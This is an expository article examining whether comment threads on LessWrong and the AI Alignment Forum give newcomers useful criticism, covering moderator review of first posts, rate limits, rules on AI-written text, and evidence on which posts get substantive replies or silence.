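# Comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as criticism of newcomers' posts

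## What the two forums are and why a newcomer would post there

LessWrong is a public web forum for discussing how to reason well and how advanced artificial intelligence might turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009 for readers of the essays on rationality he had been publishing since 2006. The AI Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site that opened in 2018, carries research on alignment, the problem of making very powerful AI systems act in keeping with human values. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, maintains both sites. Much alignment research appears on them as posts that anyone can read, and people argue about it in the comments. For a junior researcher without a supervisor, those comments may be the only criticism available.

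The replies to a post form a comment thread. Top-level comments reply to the post itself, and the comments nested below them reply to other comments. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the sum of the votes on each one is its karma. Users also earn karma from votes on what they write, and the votes of users with more karma count for more.

### How the sites fit together

LessWrong's *New User's Guide* asks for habits that are rare on the internet: stating beliefs as probabilities, looking for what would change one's mind, and admitting mistakes in public. It traces the site's interest in AI to Yudkowsky, who hoped from the start that training in rationality would help people think about AI. Moderators read every new user's first post or comment before it goes live, and the guide warns that they set an especially high bar for new users writing about AI.

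The Alignment Forum has a narrower purpose. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to a history by Pablo and other editors on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A test version opened in July 2018, and the official launch followed in October. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure estimates that in 2017 an outsider could barely learn the field from public material, or needed more than 200 hours to do so, and that by 2020 reading the best posts for 20 to 30 hours was enough. In 2017, ideas passed mostly through conversations with a few core researchers. Rohin Shah of DeepMind gave a more modest assessment in 2020, writing that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10."

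According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the two sites share a codebase, a database and user accounts. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. Its author can then reply there to every comment on it, even if they aren't a member. The Alignment Forum shows only the karma earned there, while LessWrong shows a combined score with the Alignment Forum score beside it.

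Only members may post and comment on the Alignment Forum without review, and in 2021 there were between 50 and 100 of them. Administrators offer membership to people whose LessWrong contributions existing members keep promoting. Working on alignment for a living is not enough, "even if you are doing really great work." According to the FAQ, the bar is high because each member can promote other people's writing and so acts as a kind of curator.

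Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope their post is promoted to the Alignment Forum, or they can submit it on the Alignment Forum itself. According to Bloom's confirmation message, *AF Non Member Submission Success*, a submitted post appears on LessWrong immediately, and administrators decide within three days whether to accept it. Rejected authors get at least one sentence of explanation. While deciding, the administrators watch the reaction on LessWrong and take a discussion among several Alignment Forum members as a good sign. For a non-member, the comment thread is therefore both a source of criticism and evidence that administrators use in their decision.

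In a survey of 34 early users during the Alignment Forum's test period, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5 and new machine-learning research 4.2, where a 4 meant wanting to see such a post every week or two. Summaries of earlier work scored 3.7, and good informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI scored 3.3. Those last two are probably the easiest kinds of post for a beginner to write. The sample is tiny and from 2018, though, and covers only the Alignment Forum.

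### New to the forum, or new to research

A newcomer here is someone with few or no earlier posts on the forum. Most newcomers are also early in a research career, but some are not. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) describes how a researcher was refused membership after a long and opaque process. The researcher had a safety paper accepted at an AI conference and had just spent about eight months on a review of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) that summarized 70 papers, finishing it with Owen Shen. But the researcher was new enough to the forum not to know that a button in the corner of the page opened a chat with the moderators. The researcher thought getting the paper into the conference had been easier than getting the post onto the Alignment Forum.

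An administrator replied to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that the team accepted almost nobody on application. It chose whom to invite, and used applications as background information without answering them. The administrator added that the team had considered the post's author and decided against an invitation for the time being, but conceded that it might have a blind spot about this kind of research. The administrator and the author then argued over whether a non-member could do anything except post and wait. That exchange led to a proposal for a review queue with a three-day limit and a one-sentence reason for each rejection. The FAQ of August 2021 contains this procedure, so an outsider's complaint had changed the rules within months. It helped that the complaint was about procedure and that the person who could change the procedure was in the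 thread.

By contrast, Isha Yiras Hashem (2026) writes in *What's Wrong With LessWrong?* as someone who once read the site conscientiously and still claims to "know nothing about rationalists or AI."

### How many people read, and how many answer

According to a moderator's figures from 2024, LessWrong has about 40,000 logged-out visitors and 4,000 logged-in visitors in an ordinary week. About 400 people write a total of 1,000 to 2,000 comments. That is roughly one in a hundred visitors, or about one in ten of those logged in.

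The site has grown since. Lightcone reports almost twice as many users in 2025 as in previous years, and about 65% more sessions and page views. New submissions more than tripled, although many broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. The number of published posts also rose, at least for a while. In November 2025 Lightcone hosted Inkhaven, a residency that required participants to publish every day, and *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* counted 749 posts that month, compared with 477 before. The median karma of posts by non-participants fell from 16 to 13. In the comments, one reader complained of fatigue and was glad when the volume fell again.

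At 477 posts a month, or about 110 a week, the 2024 comment volume would average nine to eighteen comments per post, and the November rate would average six to eleven. These estimates mix figures from two different years, and Lightcone says its other activity measures rose in 2025, so the real averages were probably higher. Some comments also go to old posts and short notes. An average of ten could mean that a few posts draw a hundred comments each while many draw none, which is the possibility a newcomer has most reason to worry about. The Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in its first three years, or four to five comments per post.

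### The case for joining in

The FAQ advises beginners to read a few introductory series of posts, then write up some thoughts and share them on LessWrong "to get feedback." People who went on to work in the field credit the site. In a 2023 survey by the funder Open Philanthropy, which Lightcone reproduces, about 350 people working on global catastrophic risks chose the influences that had mattered most to them. Around 40 picked LessWrong apart from Yudkowsky's own writing, and another 45 picked that writing. The careers charity 80,000 Hours got 125. Eli Rose, who works on grants at the funder, cautioned that the survey went only to people whose careers it considered successful, and that it was poor at detecting harm. The survey also can't separate the benefit of reading the site from the benefit of being criticised on it.

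*Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), by the independent researcher Wei Dai, makes the fullest case for taking part. Dai noticed that his best ideas had come out of mailing lists and forums, but he was embarrassed to tell people that he mostly commented on other people's posts. He decided to defend the practice. He specified that he was recommending it to individuals who want to do better research, not arguing that forums are a good way for a field to communicate.

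The first benefit Dai lists is that commenting takes little willpower, since it feels like play, whereas writing a full post feels more like work. Reading a post with the intention of questioning it also exposes gaps in one's knowledge, and not wanting to ask something stupid is a strong reason to fill them. Finally, commenting keeps a researcher up to date. Dai had not been following work on "counterfactual oracles", AI systems designed to answer questions as if nobody would read the answer, but he read the latest posts when he wanted to enter a contest on the subject.

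Dai also found that an argument he came up with to answer one post often applied more widely, and he would expand it into a post of his own. Following many threads at once let him combine half-formed ideas from different people. He gave updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice for which he is known, as an example. Arguing with other researchers taught him what they already believed and gave him practice in explaining things to them, so he could present new ideas efficiently. He therefore recommended commenting more, expecting it to get easier with practice, and thinking of it as something one does for oneself. He also suggested that organisations might pay people to do research this way, since he knew of none that did.

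Dai wrote that the low effort of commenting was the benefit least likely to hold for others, and that he might be an "extreme outlier", though practice might also make commenting easy for most people. The other benefits depend on this ease more than he says, because someone who finds every comment an ordeal will not write enough of them to get the rest. Almost all the benefits on Dai's list go to the person who writes the comment, and most would come even if nobody replied. The list is therefore a good argument for criticising other people's posts, but it gives a newcomer much less reason to expect useful criticism of their own.

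Anna Salamon wrote *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016) when LessWrong had lost its central place and its community was scattered over many sites. She thought good work was still appearing but no longer accumulated. She wanted to restore a single conversation, a space where people reply to one another, share terms, and build on arguments already established. When someone points out an apparent error there, others must either take the point into account or answer it. This requires a common body of posts that everyone can assume everyone else has read. Without one, a writer can keep ignoring evidence that somebody produced elsewhere, and nobody will call them out.

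Salamon and Dai both argue from experience, and neither collected data. Salamon describes a place where "if enough people upvote your writing, people will reliably read and respond." Her claim doesn't cover posts that get few votes, and a newcomer starts with no reputation to attract votes.

Hashem's post is a small piece of counterevidence. She first posted it on another discussion board, DSL, because she expects "meaningful pushback" and has often changed her mind there. LessWrong's cachet attracted her, since important people read the site. Shortly after publication, the LessWrong version had two points and no comments. One post about the site itself proves little about research posts, but it shows that a writer can come to LessWrong for its readers and still go elsewhere for criticism, two motives that are not distinguished in the official advice.

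### What would count as working

Whether a comment thread can do some of a supervisor's job depends first on who gets a substantive reply. Such a reply addresses a claim that the post's conclusion depends on, gives a reason, and leaves the author something to answer. Friendly remarks and spelling corrections are of little use here. It also depends on which criticisms persuade people. Votes and the critic's reputation both affect what readers see and believe, and a confident objection can be wrong. Finally, it depends on whether errors get corrected. For that to happen, someone must point out a real error, the author or readers must recognise it, and the text or later work must change.

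Threads can stall just before the end of that sequence, as happened with the Alignment Forum's own FAQ. A reader who had come to the field in late 2021 commented that its reading list had been a confusing place to start and left out newer courses. Another added that it had nothing on interpretability. The people who replied agreed that the list needed updating, and one offered to add a new paragraph if somebody drafted it. In November 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still recommended the same four series.

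## Moderator review of first posts

A moderator is the first person to judge a newcomer's post on LessWrong, and decides whether other readers can criticise it. By early 2026, software that detects AI-written text was rejecting many posts before a moderator saw them. Most of the evidence about this process comes from the moderators' own announcements and their arguments with users in the comments.

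### From submission to decision

When someone starts a first post, the site displays a notice from the moderators comparing the post to a university application. They ask for a clear introduction, careful reasoning and answers to the usual counterarguments.

Once the author submits the post, a detector, apparently the commercial product Pangram, scores the text for signs that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, wrote it. The site automatically rejects anything that scores above a threshold, which the moderators have not stated in their published policy.

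A moderator then reads what remains, usually quickly. In the comments on LessWrong's 2025 policy on AI text, one moderator said they tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user and so relied on stylistic cues. Raemon, another moderator, explained there that checking every doubtful contribution properly was too much work. When unsure, the team sometimes let one in and relied on automatic limits on how often its author could post. An approved post may still get no replies, but its author can normally publish without review from then on.

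When rejecting a post, a moderator ticks boxes on a list of stock reasons. Each ticked box sends the author a prepared explanation, and the moderator sometimes adds a personal note. The post then goes on a public list, usually with the reason attached, so that anyone can check the decision. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), an author who disagrees can message the team, object in a monthly open thread, or write a post about moderation. The same moderators review new users' posts and comments, so a newcomer who takes either of the last two routes needs their approval again.

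*Issue with AI alignment* is a newcomer's account of trying several of these routes. The newcomer used the site's message widget, chatted with one moderator until the conversation lapsed, emailed the team without success, and finally commented in the open thread. The moderators banned the account during this period. This is only the newcomer's side, but the reported silence is plausible. A moderator had already warned rejected authors, in a draft FAQ under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), that the team might not answer their messages and couldn't engage in a long exchange.

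### What a rejected author can learn

The moderators published seven of their stock reasons in 2023. The best ones name a fault the author can fix. "Clearer Introduction" means the first couple of paragraphs should state the main point and, ideally, the strongest argument for it. "Not addressing relevant prior discussion" means the author has overlooked arguments many readers already know, and the explanation includes advice on where to find them.

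"Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" is vaguer. The author learns that the moderators want good reasoning, a new point, new evidence or some advance on earlier discussion, and that more reading would probably help. A later version adds advice useful to anyone trained to write academic papers, which is to write a short post built on their strongest argument rather than a long, comprehensive essay. An author rejected for "Confusion / muddled reasoning" gets a stock list of possible faults, including inferences that don't follow from their premises, but can't tell from it which inference failed.

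Around the end of 2024, the top of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* listed ten rejected posts. Three were rejected under "Clearer Introduction" and three under "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content". One post asked whether superintelligence might be limited by computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to run them. The moderators rejected it for not addressing prior discussion, although the author had asked for links to research on the question. They rejected another post because its abstract should have been shorter or broken into paragraphs, which would take a minute to fix. A moderator rejected a third, saying they couldn't tell offhand whether it contained anything new.

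An author could learn even less from the rejection of *Is intelligence a process rather than an entity?*. The post suggests that intelligence is a flow arising from connections, not something an individual or system possesses. It concludes that AI developers should stop aiming for a single superintelligence and improve decentralised networks instead, then asks readers what they think. Its headings have emoji, and part of the text appears twice. The moderators said briefly that the post didn't quite meet the high bar for new users and that it was LLM-generated, and linked to a fuller explanation.

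The author could learn from this that the style was unacceptable and that any second attempt had to be in their own words, but nothing about the argument, which has an obvious gap. Even if intelligence always arises from connections, that is no reason to prefer a decentralised system, because a single AI model is also full of connections. A reader could have made this objection in two sentences, and the author could have tried to answer it.

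The moderators consider rejection kinder because a few lines from them hurt less than downvotes from many strangers. They also advise newcomers to start with something short, so as not to write thousands of words before hearing about one serious problem. Both points are sensible, but an author mostly learns from a stock reason what kind of post the moderators took theirs to be. Stock reasons rarely test a claim that the post's conclusion depends on, and the moderators haven't said how often their personal notes do.

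### The 2023 tightening and the numbers since

First-post review became much stricter in April 2023, when many people arrived, some through Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, who cared more about discussing AI than about the site's standards of reasoning. The moderators began holding new users' comments for approval and required users to have a little karma before they could vote. In the comments on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator also said that someone whose post on AI was rejected should read for about 16 hours, spend four more hours on one unanswered sub-question, and write up the result. This advice demands a lot of a newcomer, but it is more specific than most of the stock reasons for rejection.

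One critic objected that newcomers often know things the regulars don't, and that a high bar deters them. The critic added that explaining the basics to outsiders would help the regulars find weak points in their own assumptions. A moderator replied that this works only while newcomers are few compared with existing members, and that otherwise posts that ignore everything already discussed would overwhelm the site.

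The moderators began publishing a list of rejected posts in the same period. Until then they had either approved bad posts and let users downvote them, or rejected them privately. They disliked rejecting posts privately because they make mistakes and often disagree with each other. The public list let them reject posts while still allowing others to see their mistakes. One reader said the list was painful to read and gave them more respect for the moderators.

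In spring 2023 the moderators were rejecting about nine comments a day from new users, along with a few posts, while two or three comments a day from newish users met their standard. By March 2025 they were getting four or five LLM-written posts a day. Later that year Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that the team had about 30 new users to process each morning, and sometimes 60. He thought the team rejected more than half of them, and probably more than three quarters, for "LLM slop", meaning low-effort AI text.

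Raemon estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were saying they had awakened some emergent process in a chatbot. A table by RobertM, another moderator, suggested that the figure was about eight a day in the latest month, up from less than one. The table left out comments, which came to another 80 that month. Raemon couldn't fully reconcile it with the morning queue, and suspected that he was mixing up different groups of users and that postponed work was piling up. The size of the problem is therefore known only roughly. One reason for these posts may be that chatbots send people to LessWrong. A commenter spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material, and LessWrong was among the suggestions every time.

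In early 2026, Raemon wrote that the awakening stories had become rarer and more sophisticated submissions had replaced them. Typically, someone without a machine-learning background had used ChatGPT's help to run experiments on a model's internals. The write-up looked plausible at a glance but didn't explain why the experiment mattered, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these were legitimate. Most decisions about AI text involve no such debate. A user who searched the public log in March 2026 found only about a dozen manual rejections for LLM writing in six months. Software had made the great majority of the rejections.

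### How rate limits affect replies to critics

Newcomers who pass review still face rate limits, which cap how often a user may post or comment. The moderators automated these in 2023, after finding that they spent about 20 minutes a day deciding what to do about new or downvoted users. Some limits depend on a user's total karma. Others depend on recent karma, the sum for the user's last 20 posts and comments, and apply only if several people have downvoted the user, so that one angry person can't trigger them.

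| Trigger | Comments allowed | Covers replies under the user's own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day | Yes |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | 1 a day | Yes |
| Recent karma of −5, at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day | Mostly no |
| Recent karma of −15, at least 4 downvoters | 1 every 3 days | Mostly no |
| Karma of −30 in the last month, at least 5 downvoters | 1 a week | Mostly no |

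The first two rows matter most to a newcomer. Suppose someone with no karma publishes a post and five people object to it on the first day. The author can reply to only three of them that day. If downvotes on the post take the author's total karma to −1, the limit drops to one comment a day. One downvote can be enough to trigger this. Answering all five critics separately would then take five days, and they may have moved on by then. The author can still answer several people in one comment, but can't keep up a back-and-forth with anyone.

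The moderators later applied the rate limits based on recent karma only to users whose total karma is negative, because the limits had been catching people they didn't want to restrict. An established user with positive total karma can therefore answer every critic of a badly received post, while a newcomer with the same post may be limited to one reply a day.

Users complained about the original version of the limits. One pointed out that their last 20 comments went back months, so telling them to slow down made no sense. Another worried that the person they were arguing with could trigger the limit with one strong downvote, which counts for several ordinary ones. The moderator who designed the limits agreed that this could happen, since anyone who comments a lot will already have a few downvoters. He also accepted that readers sometimes downvote correct technical points they don't understand.

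The moderators defended the system by comparing the negative-karma limit to a spam filter, which occasionally catches the wrong person but lets them try again the next day. They also thought that people who blame downvotes on their unpopular opinions have usually argued badly or repeated old points. This was an impression from their daily work, and they gave no count.

### The rules on AI-written text

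LessWrong's March 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Established users could use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided typical chatbot style. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. They could also put AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

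A year later the moderators conceded that the ban on chatbot style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently on existing users." In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) they replaced it with a labelling rule. Text counts as LLM output if an LLM wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a person wrote it and an LLM substantially revised it. Authors must put all such text in a marked block that names the model. The rule exempts light editing by an LLM, code, and facts or arguments that the author found with an LLM's help, as long as the author does the writing.

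The detector doesn't check blocks marked as AI text. For all other text, the moderators extended automatic rejection to established users and lowered the threshold for everyone. They describe the new rules as more permissive than the old ones, which is true for regulars who label their AI text. The exemption makes little difference to newcomers, because a first post that consists largely of marked blocks is still "pretty unlikely" to get approved.

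The moderators justified the rule by treating writing as testimony. A reader assumes that a sentence reflects what its author believes, and may ask why the author is so confident of it. If an LLM wrote the sentence, the author may reread it and find that they aren't confident of it. This matters for comment threads because a critic could spend an hour refuting a claim that the author doesn't hold.

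Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, often dictates a rough draft, has an LLM turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He thought the rule as written would require him to label several widely read posts, and that readers would take the label as a sign of slop. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, replied that he hadn't been thinking of transcription, which was fine as long as the later editing was light, but that it would not be fine for an LLM to rewrite several sentences in a row or add paragraphs. A moderator also reported that none of Nanda's posts would have triggered the detector.

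Nanda proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. The moderators agreed that this was roughly their standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because new users said this about slop every day and even some high-karma users misjudged their own text. They offered to check doubtful cases before publication. Nanda got a public answer within one conversation, partly because the moderators could look at posts of his that they already respected. A newcomer who dictates can cite the same answer but has no earlier posts that the moderators respect.

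### Objections and replies

False rejections worry newcomers most. One new member ran their own papers through two commercial detectors, and three written without AI scored as 55 to 70 percent likely to be AI-generated. The member argued that LessWrong prizes structured, balanced prose, and that people who naturally write that way are the most likely to be flagged. LessWrong's detector may be better than those two, but the moderators did not include its error rate in their announcement. Authors who think the detector was wrong can message the team to show that they are real people, but the moderators may still not accept the post.

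The EA Forum (2026), a sister community for effective altruism, uses Pangram in a way that makes mistakes less harmful, because a false positive loses the author some readers, whereas on LessWrong it can lose them the whole comment thread. Since July 2026 the forum's software has labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written according to their Pangram score, and readers decide whether to read them. Authors can see the label while drafting and dispute it afterwards. The moderators found Pangram remarkably accurate but chose broad bands so as not to rely on that accuracy.

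People who struggle to write in English have a different complaint. In the comments on LessWrong's 2025 policy, a fluent non-native speaker said they needed an LLM to check grammar and technical terms, and couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look like AI text. They thought the rule would filter out good ideas from other cultures because of language. A moderator answered that non-native speakers were no worse off than before LLMs, that many readers can't bear LLM prose, and that moderators had no time to judge who deserved an exception. The moderators refused an exception for disabilities on similar grounds. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint and suggested risking a few grammar errors or asking a person to read the draft. The 2026 exemption for light editing covers much of what the first speaker wanted, provided the detector doesn't flag the edited text.

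Some users objected that the policy targets wording instead of accuracy. It requires no label for facts that an LLM found if a person writes the sentences around them. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, one user cited a post on solar storms, researched with an LLM's help, that the moderators had selected for promotion. Jeffrey Heninger had shown it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong." A moderator who had been defending the post then became less sure that it should have been promoted, but still thought that objections to the use of LLMs in its research missed the point.

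Another critic feared that the rules would drive automated alignment research elsewhere. In the critic's view, someone who spent weeks guiding an AI agent to a good result would have to label the write-up as AI text, and readers would group it with low-quality AI writing. A moderator replied that researchers may use LLMs as much as they like for the work itself, and that a person who had checked the result could write it up. He added that current models couldn't yet do useful alignment research at a reasonable cost, and that once they could, the site would have to rethink much more than this policy. His assessment of the models dates from March 2026 and is the part of the reply most likely to be out of date.

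Raemon thought the new rules too permissive. He thought more than three quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake to let LLMs play a significant part in their writing, and he would trust only people who had written several posts with 100 or more karma, or obviously could. He thought that anyone who posts a sentence implicitly vouches that it's interesting and worth a reader's time, whether or not it states their opinion. He had already seen obvious slop reach about 20 karma. He therefore wanted AI text to look like a quotation, so that nobody skimming would mistake it for the author's own. Habryka had deliberately made the blocks marking AI text unobtrusive, because he wanted authors to feel free to include such text and label it. Several readers couldn't tell where the blocks ended.

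Commenters on Raemon's early-2026 note raised a problem that neither design solves. LessWrong has tended to accept imperfect work from students because they learn from the response. AI text may soon look as good as a student's honest attempt, or better, but nobody learns from a reply to it. If the moderators raise their standards enough to keep it out, they also exclude the students. One commenter suggested a separate channel for student work, with lower standards.

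## Who gets a substantive reply and who gets silence

A post that passes moderator review may still get no comments, or only comments that don't address its argument. Nobody has published a count of how often either happens to newcomers who write about alignment. The evidence consists of one informal search of Alignment Forum posts, some readers' explanations of why they didn't comment, and larger studies of other websites.

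### What makes a reply substantive

A substantive reply gives the author a reasoned point to answer about a claim that the post's conclusion depends on. It doesn't have to be hostile, and a question counts if the argument depends on the answer.

An author who receives only encouragement learns that somebody read the post, but not whether the argument works. A link to earlier work is substantive only if the commenter explains which claim it affects. Otherwise the author has to guess whether the post is wrong, redundant or just related to something older. A quibble can be correct, and can even lead to an edit, without changing the conclusion. A vote without a comment gives no reason, so a downvote could mean that the post is false, badly written or familiar.

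Real comments are often harder to classify. The newcomer whom LessWrong's moderators banned during an attempt to appeal a rejection later wrote about it on the EA Forum. A reader there replied that the thoughts in the rejected post seemed "pretty scattered", which made it hard to follow and so hard to give feedback on. The newcomer was grateful, agreed that the order of the paragraphs could be better, and said that a comment like this would have led to a simpler draft. The reader had given a reason the newcomer could act on, but the comment was about presentation, so the newcomer still didn't know whether the idea was any good.

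Another case comes from the April 2023 argument over LessWrong's moderation policy. One user listed several posts that they thought deserved more discussion, including a proposal to penalise complexity in AI models through self-distillation, which means training a model on its own outputs. Another user, who had read the proposal, called it bad. They thought its author didn't understand the arguments for AI risk and hadn't read basic material, and they were tired of rearguing whether "consequentialism is simpler", meaning whether a preference for simple models would favour ones that pursue goals. This last objection addressed the proposal's substance, but the critic said they were only explaining a vote and would have commented on the post itself if they had wanted a discussion. The criticism led the first user to withdraw the recommendation, in a thread that the proposal's author had no particular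 reason to visit.

### Murphy's search

The best attempt to find neglected posts began when Vanessa Kosoy, an established researcher, mentioned on a weekly call for people working on alignment that she wanted feedback on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The post, which she had written with Alexander Appel, had been up for more than five weeks without a comment. It proposes a formal theory of naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can form beliefs about a universe that contains the agent.

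Low status can't explain why nobody had commented on Kosoy's post. She was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, and had been working on alignment for about seven years. A few months later, the podcast AXRP devoted an episode to the post, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

Evan Murphy, who was on the call, wondered how many other posts had also been overlooked. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* (2022) describes his search for original research posts on the Alignment Forum that were more than two weeks old and had at least 20 points, but no comments or pingbacks (automatic notices that another post has linked to this one) there. He ignored comments and pingbacks from a post's own authors, and left out event announcements and posts that only linked to something elsewhere.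 He chose the 20-point threshold arbitrarily, as a sign that readers had found a post at least somewhat interesting.

Murphy went through about 200 posts and published the matches as a list of examples, without calculating a rate. He warned that some of the posts might be clear and self-contained, so that readers liked them and had nothing to add. But he argued that even a 10% chance that an author was stuck for lack of feedback made the posts worth bringing back to people's attention.

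This method's main weakness for newcomers is that it skips posts with fewer than 20 points. A post by someone with no reputation may never reach that score, however badly it needs an answer. The search also missed comments on LessWrong, where much of the discussion of Alignment Forum posts takes place. For example, the Alignment Forum comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* open with an author looking back at the theory, while the LessWrong comments open with a reader who was too confused to comment on it. The search also counted a post as answered if its only comment was "nice work". Murphy accepted this point in the discussion, where he wrote that a first comment may be no use to the author.

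Counts from other websites vary too much to fill the gap. *Characterizing User Behaviors in Open-Source Software User Forums* (2022) reports that about 4% of threads got no response on the forum for the audio editor Audacity, compared with 32% on the forum for the media player VLC. Across the study's four forums, almost half of the people who started a thread never followed up on it.

To count substantive replies on LessWrong properly, someone would have to collect every newcomer's alignment post from some period, including low-scoring ones, and read the comments to judge which were substantive. All the material is public except private correspondence about rejected drafts, so the obstacle is mostly labour.

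### What happened when readers did reply

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* eventually got a long discussion, with clearer examples of substantive replies than either of the newcomers' cases above. One reader asked for an explanation, without symbols, of the theory's "monotonicity principle". An author answered that, roughly speaking, an agent of the kind the theory describes must think it better for the universe to run more computations, so the total destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome for it. The reader pointed out that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the theory could then describe humans. "The short answer is, I don't know," the author replied, before listing some possibilities.

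The post had already presented the principle as a problem, so the reader hadn't discovered the flaw. But within two comments, the reader, who had lost track of the notation, had reached what an author called, a year after publication, the strongest objection to the theory.

A different reader asked why the theory needed a set of possible physical states, since the calculation seemed to discard it at the end. The author replied that the reader's notation made no sense and gave several reasons for keeping the set, but conceded that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without it. Evidently, a comment can contain a mistake and still be substantive. When a third reader asked about confusing phrasing, the author fixed it immediately but changed nothing else in the theory.

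### Why readers stay silent

An author who gets no comments usually can't tell why. A commenter on *Writing That Provokes Comments*, a LessWrong post from around the time of the site's 2017 relaunch, called this Warnock's dilemma. Silence may mean that the post is correct and complete, that it is too nonsensical to bother refuting, or that nobody read it, understood it, or cared about it. Votes rule out some of these explanations, but an author whose post has two points can't tell whether 15 people opened it or 500 people opened it and closed it again. Administrators could see view counts, but when users asked for them, an administrator explained that showing them might encourage people to write for clicks.

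The effort of reading probably explains most of the initial silence under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. One reader commented that they wanted to understand the theory but had hit "a giant wall of math" with no intuition to guide them. They thought they could learn it with enough time, but there were many other things they also wanted to learn. Another reader wrote under Murphy's post that the dense notation had made them put off reading it until they forgot about it. They also had a new baby and a paper to revise. Neither reader thought the work was bad, and a comment summarising the main idea would have made it easier for the second to start.

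That reader's forgetfulness also supports Murphy's favourite explanation, which is that once a post has left the front page and nobody links to it, people return only if a search or a reminder sends them there. Murphy's list was a small test of this. One person thanked him for it and said it had prompted them to read and comment on another post, about how DeepMind had trained some of its agents. That person was willing to reply and had only needed a reminder. The problem has probably become worse since 2022, because LessWrong now publishes hundreds of posts a month.

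Being unknown seems to make a reply less likely. In the 2023 moderation thread, one reader said that the number of low-quality posts had made them skim more and read less by new authors. *Talk to me* (2006), a study of 6,172 messages in eight Usenet newsgroups, reports that 27% got no response and that newcomers were less likely than others to get one. But people who stayed on topic, introduced themselves, asked questions and used simpler language were more likely to get an answer, and newcomers can do all of these things in their first message.

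It is harder to show that readers ignore posts because they dislike the conclusion. A contributor to *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* noticed in 2019 that chapters of a series outside the forum's usual outlook got fewer upvotes, but that doesn't show that they got fewer replies. On the EA Forum, a writer who argues for alternatives to alignment research reported that posts attract dismissive comments when they combine an unfamiliar author, counterintuitive reasoning and an unwelcome conclusion. In this writer's experience, a post with only two of these can still do well enough. The writer now publishes more selectively and talks to established researchers one to one, where there is more room to clarify.

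However, people who disagree with a post usually have something to write about. *Writing That Provokes Comments* lists being wrong and being controversial among the surest ways to get comments. One EA Forum user checked a batch of recent posts with negative karma and found that all had comments explaining what people disliked. The person they were arguing with replied that plenty of mediocre posts with bad ideas get no comments. On this thin evidence, an unpopular conclusion seems more likely to affect the tone of the replies than to prevent them.

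Readers pass over unclear writing and old ideas for a different reason. A proper reply would take longer than the post seems to deserve. The critic of the self-distillation proposal would have had to teach its author a body of earlier work, and the reader of the "scattered" post would first have had to work out what it claimed. Skipping a proper reply makes sense for the reader in both cases, but the author could fix either fault fairly easily if somebody identified it, and has no reason to suspect a problem when nobody replies.

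Many readers also believe that they shouldn't comment unless they have something to add. A commenter on *Writing That Provokes Comments* suspected that they had picked up this rule on busier sites, where one more mediocre comment was unwelcome, but on LessWrong they sometimes ran out of things to read. Another person, used to fan-fiction sites where readers mention the lines they enjoyed, held back on LessWrong to avoid cluttering the list of recent comments. People also comment on what they feel qualified to judge, so a gossipy post about the community gives thousands of readers something to say, whereas a technical post may have only a few dozen potential critics.

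A busy thread can leave an author with as little criticism of their ideas as silence would. In *midtermist12's quick takes*, an EA Forum user describes a post about personal impact that drew plenty of engagement, but the most upvoted comments discussed whether AI had helped write it, which it had, rather than the framework it proposed.

### Whether silence drives newcomers away

People who run forums often worry that a newcomer who gets no answer will leave. LessWrong's activity data from 2019 are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. After the relaunch, the number of people posting each month recovered to about three quarters of its old level, but commenting stayed far below its earlier level. About 30% of new users came back in the first month after signing up, as in earlier years, but only about 5% were still returning after three months, down from about 20%. The team member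 who did the analysis had little confidence in these retention figures and hadn't checked them thoroughly.

The analyst also found that the median post had doubled from about 500 words to 1,000, and suspected that this was connected to the fall in commenting, since people might have moved their casual conversation to social media. Longer posts also take more effort to answer. But the data don't show whether the users who left had received replies, so it's unclear which of them felt ignored and which had merely been curious.

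Klugman (2023), in *Do First Encounters Make or Break New Users*, studied replies to newcomers on Reddit, a much larger site. She collected about 700,000 first posts, each with at least 150 characters of text and exactly one comment, and asked whether the comment's wording helped predict whether the author would post again. In her test set of 20,000 posts, about 53.5% of the authors never did, so guessing "left" every time would be right 53.5% of the time. A statistical model that used the post's score, length, timing and community, along with similar facts about the comment, was right 58.7% of the time. Adding the language of the posts and comments raised accuracy to 60.2%, or about 300 more correct guesses out of 20,000.

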